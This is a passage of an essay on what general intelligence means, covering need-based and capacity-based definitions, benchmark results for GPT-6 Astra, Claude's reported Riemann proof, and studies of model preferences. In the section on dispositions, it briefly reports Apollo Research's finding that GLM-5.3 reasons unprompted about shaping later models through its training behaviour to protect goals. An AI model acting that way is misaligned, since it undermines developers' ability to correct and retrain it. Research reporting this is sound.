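Storing food can also draw on a wider range of abilities than it seems to. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton found that scrub jays that had stolen food from other birds would move their own hidden food if another jay had watched them hide it, while jays that had never stolen left theirs in place. The birds that moved their food were meeting a single need, for food, but they drew on memory, attention to a rival and something like experience of being the thief.

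The two families of definition treat specialised skills differently. Suppose an animal had separate, excellent skills for finding food, avoiding hawks and building nests, with no general factor connecting them. Someone who defines general intelligence by needs could call the animal generally intelligent, because it satisfies many needs by its own abilities. Someone looking for abilities that carry over to new fields would disagree, and the objection would be justified if the forest burned down and none of the skills applied. A machine could likewise have a separate program for each job or one system for all of them, and studying a jay's brain doesn't show which of these an engineer has built.

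### Whether intelligence helps a species survive

Individual birds and people seem to benefit from their capacities. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence also helps a species to last. He treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system copes with particular situations, so its value depends on the situation.

His evidence begins with how long different organisms have existed. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, or 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for about three billion. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about 76% of species died out, the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food and live in burrows or in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards.

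Klotz also cites two studies of brain size that seem to conflict, though he points out that a trait can help individuals while harming their species. Birds with relatively large brains die at a lower rate, but mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear fewer at a time.

Klotz finds a further danger in what he calls the existential risk paradox. He argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. They can use the same understanding of physics or genes to cure diseases or to make weapons, so Klotz doubts that they could have the benefits without the risks.

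Comparing the ages of *Homo sapiens* and horseshoe crabs is unfair because *Homo sapiens* is a single species, while horseshoe crabs are a group of species, most of them extinct. Klotz admits that he can only compare us with lineages that have survived. His argument from mass extinctions is even weaker. He finds it significant that the palaeontologists he cites don't list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive the asteroid, but they couldn't have listed a trait they didn't measure.

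Animals without general intelligence can also ruin their own surroundings. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they depended on in winter. Three years later 42 were left. Klotz is right that the scale is new, because people could endanger everyone and not just one island's herd. But people can also see such a disaster coming, and he concedes that no other kind of species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction.

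If his doubts were justified, they would be a problem for anyone who defines intelligence by the survival of a species, as Sternberg comes close to doing. They would be less of a problem for need-based definitions like Montemayor's, which concern an agent's own needs, because a crow can satisfy all of its own needs even if its species is dying out. They wouldn't affect capacity-based definitions, since a capacity doesn't have to be good for whoever has it.

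Klotz extends the argument to AGI and thinks that even a well-aligned system would carry the same danger. The evidence from mammals does not support this, because a program has no pregnancy that could be prolonged and its owner can copy it in minutes. His remaining argument is that powerful general abilities can be used to destroy, and that would apply equally to a machine with needs and to one that only followed instructions.

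## Whether current AI systems count

EVR kept most of his cognitive capacities but could no longer manage his own life. The gap is wider in current AI systems, which do well in many fields but depend on engineers to keep them running and users to tell them what to do. Any of these systems could therefore count as generally intelligent under a capacity-based definition but not under a need-based one.

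### How GPT-6 Astra compares with proposed tests

A week after Brockman's announcement, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It concluded that none of these tests is generally accepted. They range from Turing's imitation game to a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

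| Test | What it asks for | Evidence on Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Conversation like a person's | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Creations that the designers can't account for by the design | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
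| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working from a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Specialists' exam questions | 57.2% |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | At least eight of ten very different tasks | No result at the launch |

Using earlier models' results seems fair for the imitation game, since Astra is unlikely to be worse at conversation than they were. The Lovelace test has a different problem, because its result depends partly on how well designers understand their own system. A machine could pass because its designers couldn't explain how it wrote a poem, then fail with the same poem once engineers had worked that out.

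The percentages don't show which of Astra's abilities are strongest, because the tests differ in difficulty. Astra could be better than most programmers at using a command line and still score 57.9%. It is easier to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while Sol took about 75 minutes and scored only 65.7%.

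None of these scores involves a body, although the society's list of proposed tests also covers robots and self-driving cars. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

The ten tasks come from Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy. They regard success at eight as strong evidence that a system is general. On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that Astra's ARC-AGI result was impressive but not proof of AGI, and that he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also wrote, in a passage that *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

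That is probably no longer true. One of the tasks is to turn written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had done this for a proof of about 15,000 pages. Even if that counts, a system would still need to complete seven more of the tasks.

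A single system would also have to do all of this. A company's achievements in AI may belong to several models. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only put it into checkable form.

### A proof and fifty calculations

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge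 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The check establishes that the proof is valid, but not how much of it came from Claude and how much from Alpöge. The proof also doesn't show that Claude is general, because the imaginary theorem prover would have found one too. Evidence of generality has to come from other work, such as the machine-learning research that Claude Mythos 5 carried out from high-level instructions.

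*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. Fifty problems is a small sample, but a system with a true success rate of 90% would get 49 or more right only about 3% of the time, so Astra's true rate on problems like these is probably above 90%.

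Astra can't have memorised the answers, since nobody had published them. But the calculations were well defined, so a physicist had already decided what to work out.

In September Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. It's harder to say this about AI in general after November, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

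### What follows if only capacities count

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AI became general several years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world as well as grammar, and it can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He concedes that people differ from language models, which have no clean division between language and reasoning. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or compose music.

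This is a good argument that language models are broad. But a model that can attempt any task may be bad at most of them, as the first language models were, so nearly everyone who uses the term AGI also sets a minimum level of performance.

| Definition | Where the best current systems stand |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: an educated adult's ten domains | No published score for a 2026 model |
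| Burnell and colleagues: human level in ten faculties | No results yet |
| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Human level or better on simple games, if one counts only moves |
| Legg and Hutter: goals achieved in many environments | Probably a high degree, but the definition has no threshold |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not established, and much paid work is physical |

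The charter's definition is probably the hardest of these to satisfy. Astra might outperform most accountants and lawyers and still be no help to a roofer. But someone who requires only breadth and respectable performance can reasonably call today's best systems generally intelligent, although no published test establishes what level of performance is respectable.

### The case that performance is enough

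Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had answered yes seven months before Astra, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Two of the four authors, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, are philosophers, and the other two work in computer science and linguistics.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their main argument is that, in fairness, people should judge machines the same way they judge each other. People decide whether someone understands something from what she says and which problems she solves, without looking inside her head.

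They grant that language models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and people connect it with intelligence because humans happen to have both.

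Will Conner, one of the readers, found this argument much too quick. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, the oracle isn't generally intelligent, and using it as an example assumes what Chen and colleagues need to show. He is right that the example can't refute someone who holds this view. But it does show a drawback of the view, since its defenders have to deny general intelligence to something that could answer any question about law, medicine or plumbing.

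Conner's requirement is also ambiguous. A coding agent that finds a corrupted database while fixing a website may decide to repair the database first. It has formed a new goal in a new situation, but only to finish a job for somebody else. If that is enough, some current systems already meet the requirement. If the goal has to come from the system's own motivations, the requirement is close to Montemayor's definition.

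Chen and colleagues consider it a prejudice to require a body for intelligence. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, another reader on Daily Nous, replied that they had defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, so they had little reason to object that including control of the body was too human-centred. But their definition says "almost all" tasks, so a system that can't do some physical tasks, such as catching a ball, might still meet it.

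Hawking grew up with a working body, so his example shows that an adult can reason without much movement, but not that a mind could develop without any. Conner adds that people who think general intelligence requires a body often think so because a body gets feedback from its surroundings. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets feedback too, so this is at most an argument against systems that only talk.

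On learning, Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. They are equal at chess, but the faster learner will probably be ahead if both take up Go, and that is the difference that matters under Chollet's definition. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read much less. Today's models fall far short of that standard.

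The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the appeal to behaviour altogether. He returns to the machine that looks up every reply in a table and would pass any typed test without being intelligent. When a person gives a clever answer, he argues, her audience also knows that she has a human brain and isn't reading from a phone. Similarly, shoppers can usually recognise an apple by sight, but they should check more carefully in a town where many people make convincing wax ones.

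Maudlin is right that behaviour is evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence itself, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what else one knows. But people now also know about Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude can't have looked up because no proof existed. This makes the comparison with a lookup table much less useful, though it doesn't show that Claude thinks as a person does.

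Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does. A critic of functionalism could accept every test result and still deny that the machine thinks. Montemayor would similarly object that machines that match people's results without having needs are at best extensionally equivalent to people. Neither objection affects the narrower claim that current systems can do most of the cognitive tasks people do.

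*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because many people now use AGI to mean something beyond human level, or a particular company's target. Someone might agree that a model is as general as an ordinary person but reasonably refuse to call it AGI.

### Brilliant results and silly mistakes

Someone can win a game of chess and then lock themselves out of the house, and most people would take neither event as a measure of that person's general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue for the same caution about AI, whose abilities are more uneven than a person's.

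On one view, general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and any way of reducing it to a single number would be arbitrary. The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of GPT-5's scores suggests that this is a problem in practice.

They conclude that a model that makes an obvious mistake may still have outstanding general intelligence, and that one that does superbly on an IQ test may not. Neither Marcus's list of problems nor Alpöge's proof is therefore enough by itself to show whether a model has general intelligence.

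Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A machine could outdo every human at physics, law and medicine and still not be a strict AGI if it was strangely bad at counting the chairs in a photograph. Such a machine might never become one, because engineers have little reason to remove abilities that people lack.

Even without a single scale, some comparisons aren't arbitrary. If one system does at least as well as another at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher whatever weights anyone chooses. A pattern of mistakes also reveals more than one wrong answer about a bridge. For example, a model that loses track of every job lasting more than a week has a limitation that would affect most careers.

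Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people also depend on very particular surroundings and would achieve hardly any of their goals in the deep sea. They consider it equally unfair to blame a server with a language model for doing nothing in the desert without a power source. This seems right about capacities. But under a need-based definition, the relevant difference is that a crow in the desert would look for water, even if it died before finding any, whereas the server would not look for electricity.

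### Goals, dispositions, preferences and needs

People say a model "wants" something in at least four situations. A coding agent that maintains a shop's website can illustrate them.

| What the agent has | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A goal from the prompt | Fixing the payment page by Friday | Change the prompt, and the goal changes |
| A disposition from training | Testing its code without a reminder | Change the prompt, and the habit remains |
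| A stable preference | Choosing repair work over advertising copy | Reword the choice, reverse the order, attach a cost |
| A condition for working | Electricity and enough memory | Let it fail, and the agent stops or does worse |

Current AI systems get goals from prompts. OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists filling in forms, updating customer records and organising calendars, all of which the system does because the customer needs them done.

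Current AI systems also have dispositions. A model may be polite, cautious about medicines or quick to apologise, whatever its task. Dispositions are more a part of the system than goals from a prompt, but they needn't serve it, and a habit of apologising doesn't. A disposition can also resemble concern for the future. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models, apparently to protect goals it believes its developers want.

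Electricity is the clearest need these systems have. Unlike Reachy's hunger, a loss of power has real consequences. But engineers pay the bill, replace broken chips and cool the building, so the systems, like the houseplant, don't satisfy the need *by their own abilities*, as the need-based definition requires.

If a current AI system has needs, it isn't obvious whether they belong to the trained network or to a running copy of it. A trained network in storage is a file that can go ten years without using any power. A running copy needs power, but unlike a crow, it can be paused and later restarted from a saved state. It loses something from the pause only if nobody saved its state or if its work couldn't wait.

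Memory may be a better example of a need that a current system meets for itself. With the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra could carry forward only its own notes, and without good ones it would have had to rediscover the rules of the game. Astra needed the notes to continue playing well, and it wrote them using its own abilities. However, the need existed only because Astra had a game to win, and it ended with the game. Similarly, Bostrom's sand counter would maintain its joints only so that it could keep counting sand.

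### How consistent a model's preferences are

Consistent choices are a minimum requirement for having preferences. If someone says she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, it is hard to say what she wants to drink. Researchers have tested language models for this kind of consistency.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger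 models' choices also fitted a single scale of values better than smaller models' did.

By this measure, large models' choices are far from random, but the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. Forced choices can be consistent even when the chooser doesn't care about the outcome. For example, someone pressed to say which of two strangers should win a raffle could always pick the name that comes first alphabetically.

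*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' answers to questions about values varied a great deal with the format of the question. A model could therefore have a consistent set of preferences in one questionnaire and a different consistent set in another. The low rate of circular preferences would not reveal this, because it measures consistency within a single format.

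Choices with consequences are more informative. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behavior as they moved around a virtual environment and chose topics of conversation. Some choices carried penalties or rewards. Stated preferences correlated reliably with behavior, though more closely for some models than for others. But the models' answers to questions about well-being and sense of purpose changed when the questions were reworded, even though the meaning stayed the same.

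These results make it reasonable to say that some models have preferences about some things, such as topics of conversation. They are weaker evidence of a character that stays the same in every situation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be more consistent.

Even if a model's preferences were completely consistent, they wouldn't amount to needs. A person who has always preferred Mozart to Haydn loses only some enjoyment when an orchestra plays Haydn instead. Ma and Narayanan could count a consistent preference as part of a motivation, but for Montemayor it would also have to serve something the model needs.

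### Whether general competence requires needs

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Under its proposed test, a property is a requirement only if a system without it would fall short in some substantial class of domains. The test is meant to prevent human needs from being mistaken for requirements of all intelligence. For example, people need sleep to think well, but a machine might not have to sleep.

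Bakshi, a lawyer, also requires support from at least two independent fields, and lists 23 candidate requirements. Needs would easily meet this criterion, since biologists and philosophers have both argued that general intelligence requires them. But support from two fields doesn't help if researchers in both have studied only living things. As Bakshi notes, humans are the only available example of general intelligence, so it is hard to tell which of their traits it requires and which are accidental.

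Current AI provides evidence about these definitions even for people who deny that it is generally intelligent. If a system does some kind of work well without a certain property, that property isn't necessary for the work. Claude and Astra have now done research-level mathematics and physics without looking after any needs of their own, apart from minor ones like keeping notes, so looking after one's own needs isn't necessary for work in those fields.

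The test is trivial if "having needs" only means depending on something, since every computer, even a pocket calculator, depends on power. The question is whether there is some substantial kind of work that a system can't do unless it looks after itself.

Choosing research problems and working unsupervised are weak candidates, as the examples of the grants committee and the greenhouse machine showed. Comforting a frightened patient may be a better one. A nurse who has been frightened knows something useful, but many good nurses have never had the illnesses they treat. A model can also learn from millions of people's descriptions of such experiences. It is an open question whether these descriptions are enough for all such work.

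Machines far from any engineer are a more difficult case. A probe near Jupiter has to keep its own batteries warm, because a signal from Earth takes more than half an hour to arrive. If a language model controlled the probe, it would have to look after itself or fail. But doing so would require knowledge of batteries, heaters and priorities, which a model in a data centre could have without a probe to look after, just as a doctor can know how to treat diabetes without having it. Between having needs and knowing how to meet them, only the knowledge passes the test.

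Defenders of need-based definitions can object that needs were bound to fail the test. Bakshi defines general intelligence by skill at tasks, and those tasks can always be someone else's. Under Montemayor's definition, needs would pass immediately, because a system without needs can't satisfy them. The test therefore doesn't help us choose between the two definitions, but it does show that someone who already defines general intelligence by competence has, so far, little reason to add needs to the list.

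Bakshi also looks at intelligence through law, and asks what an agent needs to take part in a system of rules instead of being a tool within it. Having something at stake may be necessary. Courts rely on fines and prison to make people keep their promises, and neither would deter a system with nothing to lose. Such a system could still be competent to draft an agreement, even if others couldn't hold it to one.
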